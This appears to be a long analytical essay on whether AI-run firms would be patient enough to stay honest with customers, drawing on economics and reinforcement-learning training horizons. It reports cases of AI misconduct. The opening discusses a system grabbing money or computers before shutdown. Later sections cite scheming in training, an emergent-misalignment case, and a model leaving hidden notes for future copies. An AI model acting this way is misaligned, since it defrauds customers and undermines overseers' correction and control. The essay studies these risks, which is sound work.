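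A system whose goals will disappear with it also has a reason to act early. A dismissed manager can pursue the same ambitions elsewhere, but a system that its developer shuts down or retrains cannot. If a system could gain lasting control of money or computers by cheating, its best chance may come before shutdown or retraining, even if waiting would otherwise improve the odds. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Salib and Goldstein argue that humans and AI systems with conflicting goals may each have reason to strike first. They propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts, to give the systems something to lose.

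Property would help most if a system kept it after retirement, because its stake would then outlast its job. A system with property would still be tempted to cheat when it expected nobody to notice, or when cheating would win it an income nobody could take away.

The argument for acting early also assumes that the system will lose its position however it behaves. If owners replace a system mainly when they catch it cheating, the threat of replacement encourages honesty. If they replace it because a better model has come out, good conduct does not delay its replacement. Developers retire most models for the second reason, and they often announce the date in advance, which gives the outgoing system a known last period. Owners could guard against cheating in that period by running both systems for a time and letting the new one check and reverse the old one's decisions.

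### Faster decisions

An AI system might make thousands of business decisions in the time a board takes to make one. A firm with an R of 15% has a discount factor from one decision to the next of 0.86 if it decides once a year and 0.9996 if it decides once a day. The daily firm looks far more patient, and theorems about repeated games require only that the discount factor be close enough to 1.

The appearance is misleading when detection takes as long as before. Let each period last D years. The discount factor per period is exp(-RD), and detection takes T/D periods, so by the time partners react, profits have lost weight by a factor of

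exp(-RD) raised to the power T/D = exp(-RT)

How often a firm makes decisions does not change the result, because a firm that decides more often also has more chances to cheat before it is caught. In the worked example, detection takes one year, so a firm that decides daily has 365 chances to cheat before its customers notice the first instance. The result is 0.86 whether the firm decides daily or yearly, and honesty requires at least 0.75.

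Speed does help if it lets buyers detect poor quality sooner. With their own AI systems, buyers might test goods on delivery, compare thousands of transactions and warn one another within hours. But some defects take time to appear. A shirt has to go through several washes before poor dye fades, and a building may stand for years before bad foundations show.

Speed can also increase the gain from cheating. A fast system might take deposits from many more customers before the first complaint, while demand still limits its honest trade. If cheating earned eight times as much as honest trade instead of four, the 15% firm would stay honest only if cheating were detected within 11 months, instead of 23. It would then cheat if detection took a year, even though its patience had not changed.

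A fast AI system could conceivably discount the future by how much thinking it does instead of by calendar time. If it discounted at 5% for each year's worth of human thought and did ten years' worth every calendar year, it would discount at about 50% per calendar year. There is no particular reason to expect AI systems to work like this, but the example shows that running faster need not make a system more patient.

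### Noisy evidence of cheating

We have assumed so far that buyers eventually find out for certain who cheated, but in many trades they see only hints. A delivery may be late because the supplier neglected it or because of a storm. Punishing bad signs discourages cheating, but buyers who punish every one will also drop honest suppliers.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) distinguishes three changes that are equivalent when partners can observe each other's actions perfectly: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and quicker reporting of results. When observation is imperfect, a lower interest rate still makes more cooperation possible, but shorter periods and quicker reporting make less possible once the interest rate is low.

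Shorter periods do harm by making cheating harder to detect. Suppose that buyers see a satisfaction score that varies by chance, and that cheating lowers the average score over a full year by three standard deviations, which is easy to spot. Chance affects the average more over shorter periods. Measured in standard deviations, the drop therefore shrinks with the square root of the time, to about 0.87 in one month's score and 0.16 in one day's.

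As in the worked example, a year of cheating earns the seller an extra 3h, and losing its customers for good costs it 6.7h. To deter cheating, buyers must ensure that it raises the chance of a boycott by at least 45 percentage points if the seller decides yearly, or about 0.12 points if it decides daily. The right-hand column shows how often chance alone would ruin an honest seller if buyers judged each period separately and used the most lenient pass mark that deters cheating.

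| How often the seller decides and buyers judge | Effect of cheating on the score, in standard deviations | Chance that an honest seller is boycotted within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 3 | 0.1% |
| Monthly | 0.87 | about 6% |
| Daily | 0.16 | about 50% |

These figures overstate how well frequent decisions work. An honest seller who will probably lose the customers anyway has less reason to protect them, so buyers need a stricter standard, which produces more false alarms. With this effect included, no pass mark works for daily decisions.

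Sannikov and Skrzypacz reached a result of this kind in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007). Two firms that sell identical goods cannot sustain any collusion if noisy information about the market arrives continuously and each firm can respond quickly. Customers benefit when this kind of cooperation fails, but Sannikov and Skrzypacz note that the same logic extends to many other kinds of partnership.

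The harm depends on how the evidence arrives. If cheating causes sudden, distinct events, such as a machine breaking down, a day of cheating brings a day's gain and a day's extra risk of such an event. Both shrink together as periods get shorter, so cooperation can survive. Cooperation does worse when the only sign of honesty is occasional good news, because even an honest partner produces none on most days.

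Quicker reporting also does harm, because a seller who sees the score every day can cheat after a lucky run, when the average is safely above the pass mark. Partners can limit this by releasing results in batches, as an auditor does with an annual report. They may therefore need to release results less often when an AI-run organization makes decisions faster, unless the faster systems also make the evidence much clearer.

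### Forecast errors that look like impatience

A decision-maker may care about next year as much as this year and still give next year's profits less weight, because it cannot forecast them well. Gabaix and Laibson set out this theory in *Myopia and Discounting*.

Suppose an agent has to judge a payoff u that will arrive in t years. Before thinking about the case, it expects payoffs of this kind to average zero, with variance V. It then imagines the future and arrives at an estimate

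s = u + error

The error is zero on average, and its variance grows in proportion to the delay, so it equals Nt. A sensible agent does not take the estimate at face value. With normally distributed payoffs and errors, the best guess, given s, is

s × V / (V + Nt)

Dividing top and bottom by V, and writing a for N/V, gives s/(1 + at). Since the errors average out, the agent on average values the payoff at

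u / (1 + at)

An agent with no time preference therefore behaves as if it discounted the future. The constant a is the variance of the forecasting error at one year, divided by the variance of such payoffs. The table compares a good forecaster and a poor one with a firm that discounts at a constant 15%.

| Delay | Good forecaster, a = 0.05 | Poor forecaster, a = 0.5 | Constant 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
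| 1 year | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 5 years | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 10 years | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 20 years | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The poor forecaster discounts the near future much more steeply than the distant future, and this can make it change its mind. It prefers 130 in six years to 100 in five, but if the choice is between 100 now and 130 in a year, it takes the 100. A firm like this might cheat today while sincerely planning to be honest from next year, which would make no sense with a constant discount rate.

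In Gabaix and Laibson's theory, agents discount the future less when they can forecast it better, which they can if they are more intelligent, know the field better or have more time to think. Unlike some people with weak self-control, these agents don't want to bind themselves in advance, because each choice is the best they can make with the forecasts they have. An earlier version of their paper *Myopia and Discounting* describes patience as highly unstable because it changes with the accuracy of forecasts. An AI system with more data and computing time than a human board might therefore act more patiently even if it cared no more about the future. It might act less patiently in an unfamiliar market.

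The effect depends on the agent's starting expectation. The formula pulls estimates toward zero because it assumes the agent starts by expecting zero. If the agent starts by expecting next year's trade to resemble this year's, its estimate is pulled toward this year's profits, so it may still protect its reputation even if it forecasts poorly. Gabaix and Laibson consider agents who use current rewards as a rough guide to future ones.

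If the starting expectation is zero, forecast errors can decide whether a firm is honest. The next table adds these errors to the worked example with a one-year detection time. A fast-changing market makes forecasting harder and raises ending risk, since a new product may end the trade. In the last row, an AI system forecasts twice as well as the poor forecaster, but ending risk has risen from 5% to 15%.

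| Situation | a | R before forecast errors | Value of honest trade | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 | 15% | 6.7h | 3.7h |
| Good forecaster | 0.05 | 15% | 5.2h | 3.6h |
| Poor forecaster | 0.5 | 15% | 2.4h | 3.0h |
| Forecasts twice as good as the poor forecaster's | 0.25 | 15% | 3.3h | 3.3h |
| The same forecasts, faster-changing market | 0.25 | 25% | 2.4h | 3.2h |

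Halving the poor forecaster's errors makes honesty and cheating equally attractive. The added risk that the trade will end then makes cheating the better choice again. Better foresight cannot preserve a trade that is about to end, and an accurate forecaster will foresee the ending.

### Whether AI strategists would unsettle markets

A formal model in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* suggests that if AI systems ran every firm in an industry, they would settle into a routine rather than invent new products and copy one another so fast that no position lasted.

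In the model, each firm lets an AI agent choose its strategy. The agent has a list of possible business models, possibly trillions, and a set of theories about what each would lead to. In every period it picks the business model with the highest forecast profit over a fixed number of future periods, observes the result and updates its beliefs. It never learns what the other options would have led to. The main theorem is that after some finite time, the agents almost certainly predict the results of their own choices nearly perfectly and choose the best option given their beliefs. They then have little reason to experiment, even though most of the list may remain untried and some of their beliefs about it may be wrong.

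An example with two firms shows how this can keep prices high. Each firm can restrict its output to 22.5 units, produce a competitive 30, or produce 45. If both restrict output, each earns about 1,013. A firm that switched to 30 while its rival still restricted output would earn 1,125. But both agents initially believe that producing 30 would earn only about 778 and that restricting output would earn 837. They restrict output, earn more than they expected, and so never try producing more.

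These firms hold back because they are mistaken about what they could gain now, so their restraint doesn't depend on patience. In the usual theory of collusion, firms hold back because they fear later punishment. An AI-run seller could likewise stay honest because it never found out that cheating is profitable, or keep cheating because it never discovered what a good reputation is worth. A record of good conduct is therefore weaker evidence of patience than it would be from a seller known to understand what it could gain by cheating.

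A settled market would still favour honesty by lowering ending risk and making forecasts easier, and high profits would give firms more to lose. However, the model assumes much of this stability. The rule that turns business choices into results never changes, and one of each agent's theories matches what the firm will actually observe. The paper calls this second assumption strong and deliberately favourable to AI. It also considers only firms already in the market, and acknowledges that newcomers with unfamiliar business models might disrupt them. Firms in a settled market can still launch new products under the same business model.

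The fixed planning horizon also matters for reputation, because an agent that looks only a few years ahead leaves out most of what it would lose by cheating. In the worked example, with an R of 15% and a one-year detection time, an agent has to look at least 5.4 years ahead before honesty is the better choice. Without discounting, it would still have to look four years ahead. Owners who care about a firm's long-run value may still install a system that cheats because its forecasts stop too soon.

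The model takes each firm's discount rate as given, so it cannot show whether AI strategists are more patient than human managers. It shows that patience can unsettle a market. A human manager may add a new business model to the agent's list, which costs money immediately and disrupts the existing routine while the agents relearn. The gains come later, and only if the market returns to its earlier profitable state instead of turning to fierce competition. If the manager thinks that return is more likely than not, the move is worthwhile for a firm with a low enough cost of capital. A patient firm may therefore raise its rivals' ending risk.

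## Owners, interest rates and competition for capital

An AI system that chooses a firm's strategy needs a discount rate, and in most firms the owners will supply it. They compare the firm's profits with what their money could earn elsewhere, so their rate depends on interest rates. An economic boom driven by AI could change those rates. Over several decades, competition for capital may also shift ownership toward patient investors, because they save more.

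### AI managers and their owners

A human manager has a discount rate separate from the firm's. In the estimates for human-run firms, the middle firm had an R of 14.5%, while its chief executive, who held no shares and expected to leave in about eight years, had an R of 27.5%. An AI manager that simply follows the owners' instructions has no salary to protect and would apply the 14.5%. If cheating earns four times as much as honest trade, honesty would be more profitable at that rate when cheating is detected within two years, compared with one year at the chief executive's rate.

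The firm gains this patience only if its owners are more patient than a human manager would be. Suppose the owner plans to sell within a year and wants the highest profit before then, whatever happens to the firm's customers afterwards. A human manager might resist because they think this is wrong or because a scandal would damage their career. An AI manager built only to follow instructions would carry out the plan.

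Owners also have to state what they want in a form the system can act on. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs point out in *Transformative AI and Firms* that firms can delegate a task to a machine more easily if they can state it as a quantity to maximize. This year's profit is such a quantity, but customers' trust is much harder to measure. An owner who cares about the next twenty years may therefore give the system a target that covers only the next year. A human manager given the same target might have understood that the owner also cared about the later years.

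A listed company's thousands of shareholders have different plans, so the share price is the obvious target to give an AI manager. That manager would have the same reason as a human to cut research when profits are about to fall short of forecasts, and it could probably calculate the cut more exactly. The executives surveyed by Graham and colleagues feared missing a forecast because investors might suspect hidden problems. But if investors could inspect an AI manager's instructions and records, they might rely less on one quarter's profit.

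A family that owns a private company can decide how long to wait for profits, and an AI manager would follow that decision until the family changed its instructions. The company would still have to satisfy its lenders, who can force it to put this year's cash ahead of later profits.

### Organizations without owners

An organization with no owners would have no shareholders to satisfy, so its discount rate would come from its founding documents or from the AI system's own goals. It could therefore be patient or impatient. It could not raise money by selling shares and would have to rely on loans and its own profits. Its lenders could still close it down, and so could the companies that supplied its computing power or its model.

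American law may already allow something close to this. In the opinion article *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, Davis (2026) explains that US states compete for registration fees, which makes it easy to set up an anonymous company, even one controlled by an AI system. He quotes the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who argues that the system could then exercise the company's rights, including owning property and making contracts. LoPucki adds that governments could hardly regulate such control, because a company can easily move to a state with looser rules.

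A company controlled by an AI system can still have an owner, and even an anonymous owner can change the system's instructions or withdraw the money. Davis cites no case in which a court has upheld AI control of a company, let alone a company without an owner. An ownerless AI-run organization therefore looks feasible in the United States but legally uncertain.

Davis also suggests governments could require companies to reveal their owners and directors, and could bar non-human ones. The possibility of such a law adds to ending risk. If an ownerless organization were otherwise as patient as the most patient human-run firm in the estimates, with an R of 6.4%, a 10% yearly risk of forced closure would raise its R to 16.4% and cut the longest detection time at which honesty pays from 4.5 years to 1.75 years.

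### Investment funds that use AI

AI can also affect a human-run company's patience through its shareholders. Huang and You, in *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment*, studied 3,642 actively managed US share funds between 2010 and 2023. They counted a fund as an AI fund from the quarter in which it first hired a manager with AI expertise. They used a language model to identify this expertise from managers' biographies and checked its classifications by hand. By 2023 there were 172 AI funds, about 8% of the sample.

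Huang and You compared how much of each company's stock a fund bought or sold in a quarter with how the company's earnings later changed. A fund that tends to buy before earnings rise and sell before they fall probably has useful information about them. AI funds' trades were better than other funds' trades at predicting earnings one to four quarters ahead, but worse at predicting earnings nine to twelve quarters ahead.

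Because funds that hire AI experts may already have differed from other funds, Huang and You matched each one with a fund of similar size, age, trading activity and number of holdings. After adopting AI, the funds became better at predicting near-term earnings and worse at predicting distant earnings, and the gain and loss were about equal. The pattern also held for shares that a fund owned both before and after the change, so a switch to more predictable companies cannot explain it. The funds' portfolio turnover rose by more than a third, while the matched funds' turnover hardly changed.

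In the May 2025 version of their study, Huang and You found the improvement at one to five quarters ahead. That version's broader definition of an AI fund also counted funds that had AI-related patents or described using AI in their prospectuses, which gave 333 AI funds.

One reason for the pattern is a shortage of data. A decade of quarterly results gives fewer than 30 observations for learning to forecast earnings three years ahead, and most of those overlap. A correct long-range forecast also takes years to pay off, and unforeseen events may spoil the investment in the meantime. Huang and You therefore describe the change as a sensible use of limited attention rather than a failure to care about the future.

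The funds' trading could make the companies they own less patient by changing share prices. Huang and You found that where AI funds held more of a company's shares, the price reflected the next year's earnings more closely and third-year earnings less closely. The company's investment also responded less to its market value. Both patterns appeared when a fund that already owned shares in a company adopted AI, so AI funds' choice of unusual companies does not fully explain them.

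Such a change gives a manager whose pay depends on the share price less reason to be honest. Refusing to cheat customers protects profits several years away, but the manager benefits from them now only if investors expect them and pay more for the shares. If the price mainly follows this year's earnings, cheating raises the manager's pay until customers find out.

That last step is an inference, since Huang and You did not measure cheating or discount rates. AI funds held only 3.3% of a company's shares on average, and other investors could specialize in long-range forecasts. Managers who find the share price less informative may also rely more on their own plans, which could make them less sensitive to short-term pressure. When Huang and You measured AI ownership by the percentage of shares held, one of the two share-price tests gave weaker evidence that prices had lost long-term information.

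The results apply even less directly to AI-run organizations. Human managers ran the AI funds, and most of the data predate ChatGPT. A fund also forecasts many companies from outside, while an AI system running one company would have that company's customer records. The AI system would still have few past examples of how a lost reputation affects profits over ten years.

### How growth affects interest rates and patience

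If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so interest rates rise. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) apply this reasoning to AI that could greatly speed up economic growth. The simplest version is the Ramsey rule,

real interest rate = ρ + bg

where ρ is people's time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and b measures how much they dislike having less to spend in some years than in others. Economists usually put b between 0.5 and 5. With b = 1 and ρ = 1%, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives an interest rate of 31%.

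If a firm's trade grows with the economy, that growth offsets some or all of the rise in interest rates. Ignoring ending risk, and treating the interest rate as the firm's cost of capital, its effective discount rate is

R = ρ + bg - g = ρ + (b - 1)g

With ρ = 1% and b = 2, R rises from 3% at 2% growth to 21% at 20% growth. If b is 1, R stays at 1% whatever the growth rate. If b is below 1, faster growth makes the firm more patient.

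The next table adds an ending risk of 5% a year and again assumes that cheating earns four times as much as honest trade. Each cell gives R and the longest detection time at which honesty pays. The last column describes a firm whose trade grows slowly while the rest of the economy booms.

| b | Economy and trade grow 2% | Economy and trade grow 20% | Economy grows 20%, trade grows 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
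| 0.5 | 5%, 5.8 years | -4%, no limit | 14%, 2 years |
| 1 | 6%, 4.8 years | 6%, 4.8 years | 24%, 14 months |
| 2 | 8%, 3.6 years | 26%, 13 months | 44%, 8 months |

Where R is negative, honesty is more profitable than dishonesty, no matter how long dishonesty takes to detect. This assumes the firm's trade can grow by 20% a year forever, so the entry is better read as a sign of great patience than as a forecast.

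Interest rates apply to human-run and AI-run firms alike, so a rise would not by itself make one kind more patient than the other. The difference would come from how fast their trade grows. If AI-run organizations captured most of the new business, they could have an R of 26% while human-run firms in stagnant trades had an R of 44%. The AI-run organizations would then be more patient than those firms, but still less patient than the middle human-run firm is today.

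The timing of the boom also matters. If b = 2 and growth rises from 2% to 20% only after ten years, the value of honest trade falls from 12.5h to 8.6h, because the firm discounts profits beyond year ten more steeply. Cheating with a one-year detection time is worth 3.8h either way, still less than honest trade, so the firm stays honest.

The risk of human extinction also raises interest rates, since people save less if they may not live to spend the money. A 2% yearly risk adds about two percentage points to the interest rate and to R, whatever the value of b, because no extra growth offsets it. A firm that uses the market interest rate should not count this risk again as part of its ending risk.

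Chow and colleagues support their argument with data from inflation-linked bonds and with professional forecasts for 89 countries. Real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. The data include no jump to anywhere near 20% growth, so the figures for a boom rest mainly on the theory. Chatterji and colleagues also expect firms' cost of capital to rise quickly if advanced AI needs a great deal of capital, but they cite Chow and colleagues for this.

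### Why interest rates might not rise

The Ramsey rule leaves out uncertainty. If AI might make people much richer but they might also lose their incomes to it, they may save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates. Chow and colleagues describe two further exceptions. New products could make extra spending valuable enough that people still want to save for a future in which they are richer. People might also care mainly about how much they have compared with others, so growth that enriches everyone would give them no reason to save less.

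Even if interest rates fell, firms might not become more patient. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the summary of a paper in which the economist Caleb Maresca models AI that can do most human work. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero, but the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

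A firm that raises money by selling shares has to cover this extra return. If its trade grows with the economy, its R, excluding the risk of ending, starts at 4% plus the safe interest rate and rises to more than 9%. It therefore becomes less patient unless the safe rate started above about 5%.

Bond yields have so far fallen around major AI model releases, contrary to the simple prediction that they would rise. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 such releases between November 2022 and December 2025. At some maturities, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

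Andrews and Farboodi offer several explanations. Investors may have lowered their expectations of growth or come to see an extreme outcome as less likely. The gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save much of their income, or faster growth may make government debt safer. The data are not enough to determine which explanation is right. Whether yields rise or fall may also depend on who can use the model. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which builds on an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, Björkegren found that yields rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

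In the Mercatus Center's March 2026 interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin discusses why interest rates do not yet reflect the growth that Silicon Valley expects. A change of 0.1 percentage points is in any case tiny compared with the range of 6% to 26% for human-run firms. Gormsen and Huber's results suggest that a typical firm would pass on only about a quarter of the change to its hurdle rate over three or four years. An AI manager instructed to follow the market could adjust its hurdle rate at once, making the firm more patient when rates fell and less patient when they rose.

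The AI boom may affect an AI-run organization's risk of shutting down sooner than it affects interest rates. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and are forecast to spend roughly double that in 2026. They warn that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. An AI-run organization that depended on one of them for its model or computing power would share some of that risk.

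### Whether patient investors come to own more

Patient investors spend less of their income, so their wealth should grow faster. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley are known for their work on when markets favour such investors. The Ramsey rule gives a simple version of the argument. An investor with time preference ρ who can earn a return r lets their spending, and eventually their wealth, grow at a rate of

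(r - ρ) / b

Suppose two investors both earn 5% and have b = 1, but one has a time preference of 1% and the other of 5%. The patient investor's wealth grows by 4% a year, while the other's stays the same. The ratio between their fortunes doubles about every 17 years and is about 55 times larger after a century. If b is 2 for both, doubling takes about 35 years.

The patient investor must also invest well. The advantage would disappear if bad forecasts reduced this investor's return from 5% to 1%, or if theft, taxes or careless heirs took 4% of the fortune each year. The two investors must be equally willing to let their spending vary over time, or the difference in b may outweigh the difference in patience.

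Patience brings a larger share of wealth only to those who are more patient than their rivals. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that expect the richest to control the most AI labour in future. In this model, the households all save heavily to get ahead, which drives up interest rates, but their shares of wealth do not change.

Even if patient investors come to own more, their companies become more patient only if managers use the owners' discount rate. Investors may also fund the wrong firms. Until customers find out, a firm that cheats can report four times the profit of an honest rival, and investors who judge firms by last year's results will give it more capital.

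### Why patient organizations have not taken over

If the argument is right, very patient organizations should own much of the world by now. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson points out that financial returns have long been well above the rate of economic growth. An organization that earned two percentage points more than the growth rate and reinvested everything would increase its share of the world's wealth about sevenfold in a century. Organizations can outlive people, so Hanson asks why they do not save more.

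One of the three explanations he considers is biological. A child carries only half of each parent's genes, so evolution may have led people to value benefits to the next generation about half as much as benefits to themselves. With generations of 25 to 30 years, that implies a discount rate of 2% to 3% a year. A reader replied that aging explains most discounting better, because people have little reason to leave money to a future self who will be old.

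Hanson's second explanation is that people plan poorly for the long term, and that those in charge of a large fund may steal from it. He notes that projects costing more than a billion dollars usually run late, go over budget and deliver less than promised. Organizations may therefore have learned to invest in things that are harder to steal, such as converts to a religion. He prefers the explanation that human cultures have not yet found a reliable general way to entrust wealth to an organization for the long term, although they have succeeded in some areas.

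AI-run organizations could avoid some of these obstacles. An AI system does not age or divide its genes among children, although its human owners do. Copies of a tested system could check one another for theft. If this worked, they might be the kind of reliable trustee that Hanson thinks is missing.

Planning is a more doubtful advantage, since the funds that Huang and You studied became worse at long-range forecasting after adopting AI. A faithful trustee also would not protect the fortune from taxes, wars or a government that disliked its size. Outsiders might object more strongly to an AI-run fortune than to a human one, and they would have more reason to take it as it grew.

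Overcoming Bias' *Long Views Are Competitive* predicts that our descendants will take much longer views than we do. Hanson argues that a long horizon makes competition more important. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals can expect to survive the next year but perhaps not the next few decades. A patient organization therefore cannot sacrifice profit freely, even for a good cause, if it wants to survive long enough to benefit.

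Selection through saving would also be slow. In the example with two investors, the patient one needed 17 years to double its wealth relative to the other's, while developers now replace their models every year or two. For the next few decades, the choices of owners and developers will probably affect the patience of AI-run organizations more than the growth of patient investors' wealth will.

### The case for deliberately impatient AI systems

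If patient AI systems might eventually own most things, people could try to prevent this by making them impatient. A participant in an online forum proposed building AI systems with a steep discount rate, arguing that people cannot easily control very patient agents through market incentives. A patient agent can save until it no longer needs anything people offer. With b = 1 and a return of 5%, an agent with a time preference of 50% would instead run down its wealth by 45% a year.

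Another participant replied that people should give AI systems the right goals from the start rather than rely on markets to control them, because the machines would soon hold all the wealth and people would have nothing left to bargain with. The first participant answered that impatient systems would have little interest in investing and so would not accumulate all the wealth. The first participant also argued that people's wishes change, and that trade lets them influence a system after they have built it. The other participant thought a system's power mattered more than its discount rate, because a powerful enough system would get its way however patient or impatient it was.

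Neither participant discussed how the proposal would weaken reputation as an incentive for honesty. If an AI system with a time preference of 50% ran the middle human-run firm and applied that rate to its profits, R would rise from 14.5% to 53%. Honesty would then be profitable only if customers detected cheating within about six and a half months, instead of two years. Threats of distant punishment would also have little effect on the AI, and a small immediate bribe could outweigh a large later loss.

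A designer might avoid this drawback by giving the system different discount rates for different things. The forum critic suggested that a system which wants for people what they want for themselves would discount their welfare as they do, without having any time preference of its own. Similarly, an AI manager could apply the owners' 11.5% rate to the company's profits while steeply discounting any reward to itself. It would then protect the company's reputation but have little reason to build a fortune for itself. This works only if the system keeps the two rates separate, and a system that could increase its own immediate reward by damaging the company would still have a reason to do so.

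## What training does to an AI system's horizon

Designers can tell a finished language model which discount rate to use, but any weight it gives to later results without being told comes from training. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring process gives the result a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The reward may be based on people's preferences, a fixed rule such as whether a program passes its tests, or the judgment of another model.

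An episode is the stretch of activity over which the training algorithm adds up rewards, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user. Training can make a system short-sighted by giving less weight to rewards that arrive late in an episode, or by ending the episode early.

### Discounting and the end of an episode

The standard formula credits each action with

next reward + γ × the reward after it + γ² × the one after that + ...

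and so on until the episode ends. Here γ is the discount factor per step. At 0.99, a reward's weight falls to about 37% after 100 steps. The table shows how much weight an action at the start of an episode gives to later rewards.

| Training set-up | 10 steps later | 100 steps later | 1,000 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.95, long episode | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| γ = 0.99, long episode | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
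| γ = 1, episode ends after 200 steps | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A γ of 0.99 would make a business more patient the longer each step lasts. With quarterly steps, it corresponds to an effective discount rate R of about 4% a year, below the whole range for human-run firms. With weekly steps, R is about 52% a year, and with daily steps, about 367%.

The last row describes a system that is perfectly patient for 200 steps and gives no weight to anything after that. The AI strategists in the earlier model always looked the same number of periods ahead. Here the episode ends at a fixed point, so the system has less future to protect as the end approaches, like a seller with a known closing date.

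### How developers reward language-model agents

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods, finds that nearly all training frameworks for language models set the discount factor γ to 1. Many give a single reward at the end, such as a score for a correct answer. Every step then receives the same credit, however long the response. The episode usually ends when the model produces a marker that closes its answer, so the model influences how long the episode lasts.

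Agents that act over many turns are often trained with a single reward at the end. *EPO* (2025) trained agents on simulated household chores and science experiments, with a reward of 1 or 0 at the final turn and no discount for delay (γ = 1). *Self-Credit* (2026) gives a single reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer of an agent that uses outside tools.

Some training methods do discount later rewards. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives all of an agent's decisions credit for the final outcome and adds discounted credit for individual steps. *ProCredit* (2026) tested the effect of such discounting by raising the discount factor, γ, from 0.95 to 1, which removes it. The share of tasks completed rose by about 3 percentage points for a model with 4 billion parameters, 10 for one with 9 billion and 13 for one with 35 billion. At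 0.95, the two smaller models had learned to finish in fewer turns, because the shortest of several successful attempts at a task almost always received the most credit.

When an agent has only one reward to collect, a discount factor (γ) of 0.95 teaches it to collect that reward quickly. The agent never has to choose between a smaller payoff now and a larger one later, so it doesn't learn how to weigh this year's profit against next year's.

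Designers can also train an agent on how its actions affect later tasks. In *PROVE* (2026), which trains agents not to collude, agents work through a series of episodes and write themselves a private note after each one. The algorithm rewards each note according to how well the agent does in the next episode. It does not train the last note, because no episode follows it. A series contains hundreds of model calls, which is long by the standards of this research, but the number of calls is a poor measure of calendar time.

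None of these tasks resembles running a company until its customers discover that the dye has faded. The leading AI companies publish little about how they reward their commercial models, so those models may train on longer episodes than the ones in these papers. But the time needed to score each attempt limits how long episodes can be. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023), a report on whether advanced systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, considers training a system to maximize a company's profit over the next year. Each attempt would take a year to score, and reinforcement learning needs many attempts, so developers would have to use a simulation or reward something they can observe sooner.

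### Goals within and beyond the episode

A system trained on short episodes may still end up with long-term goals. If a developer rewards a system for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes, it may learn to want coins within ten minutes or as many coins as possible over all time. As Carlsmith points out, both goals can earn the same reward, so the reward alone does not determine which one the system acquires. Similarly, some people care about the next trillion years, even though evolution could not have selected for that concern.

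Carlsmith defines an episode as the period over which training can penalize a system for ignoring the results of its actions. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, it cannot penalize a system for ignoring anything that happens more than six months after it acts, and the episode may be much shorter than that. A goal is within-episode if it concerns only results inside this period, and beyond-episode if it extends past it.

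This limit may not match the unit that developers call an episode. Carlsmith describes a test that Krueger and colleagues ran on simple agents in 2020. Each day, treated as one episode, an agent chose between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. Agents trained by a basic method learned to take the point. Some agents trained by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, gave the points away almost 90% of the time, although the algorithm ignored later days' rewards. Agents that often gave points away also often received them, which raised the estimate for giving.

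A firm that trained its system on the same live business over several quarters could get a similar surprise, because customers kept in one quarter bring in profit in the next. Developers may also train many versions of a system and keep the one that does best in its final quarter. This favours versions that gave up early profit to build a customer base, though Carlsmith expects such selection to be weaker than the direct effect of rewards.

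Pretraining is another possible source of longer horizons, since human writing is full of people who save for their children or build companies to last. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare a reward to an incomplete contract, because a reward cannot specify what the designer wants in every situation. Nobody can therefore be sure what goal the system has learned. They cite a model trained only to insert security flaws into code, which also began advising a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin. If narrow training can have such unrelated effects, training on short tasks might also make a system care more or less about the distant future.

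Training on written principles may also affect an AI system's horizon. Anthropic trains its model Claude on a document, called a constitution, that aims to give it a stable identity. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a system trained this way may identify with every copy of the model rather than only the copy at work. If it values reward for its own sake, it may then value the rewards of other copies in later episodes. Hadfield and Koh mention a safety test in which Claude expected to lose its memory and tried to leave hidden notes for future copies. However, the essay also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally expresses concern about a conversation ending, as if it identified with the single copy.

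The essay's lead writer gives a 55% chance that near-future reward-seeking systems will care only about the current episode, and a 45% chance that they will care about later episodes. The 45% includes 25% for systems that would behave strategically in training to protect that goal. These are one person's tentative judgments. They also concern reward rather than company profit, and a system could care about reward in every future episode without caring whether the company survives.

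### Whether long-term goals arise naturally

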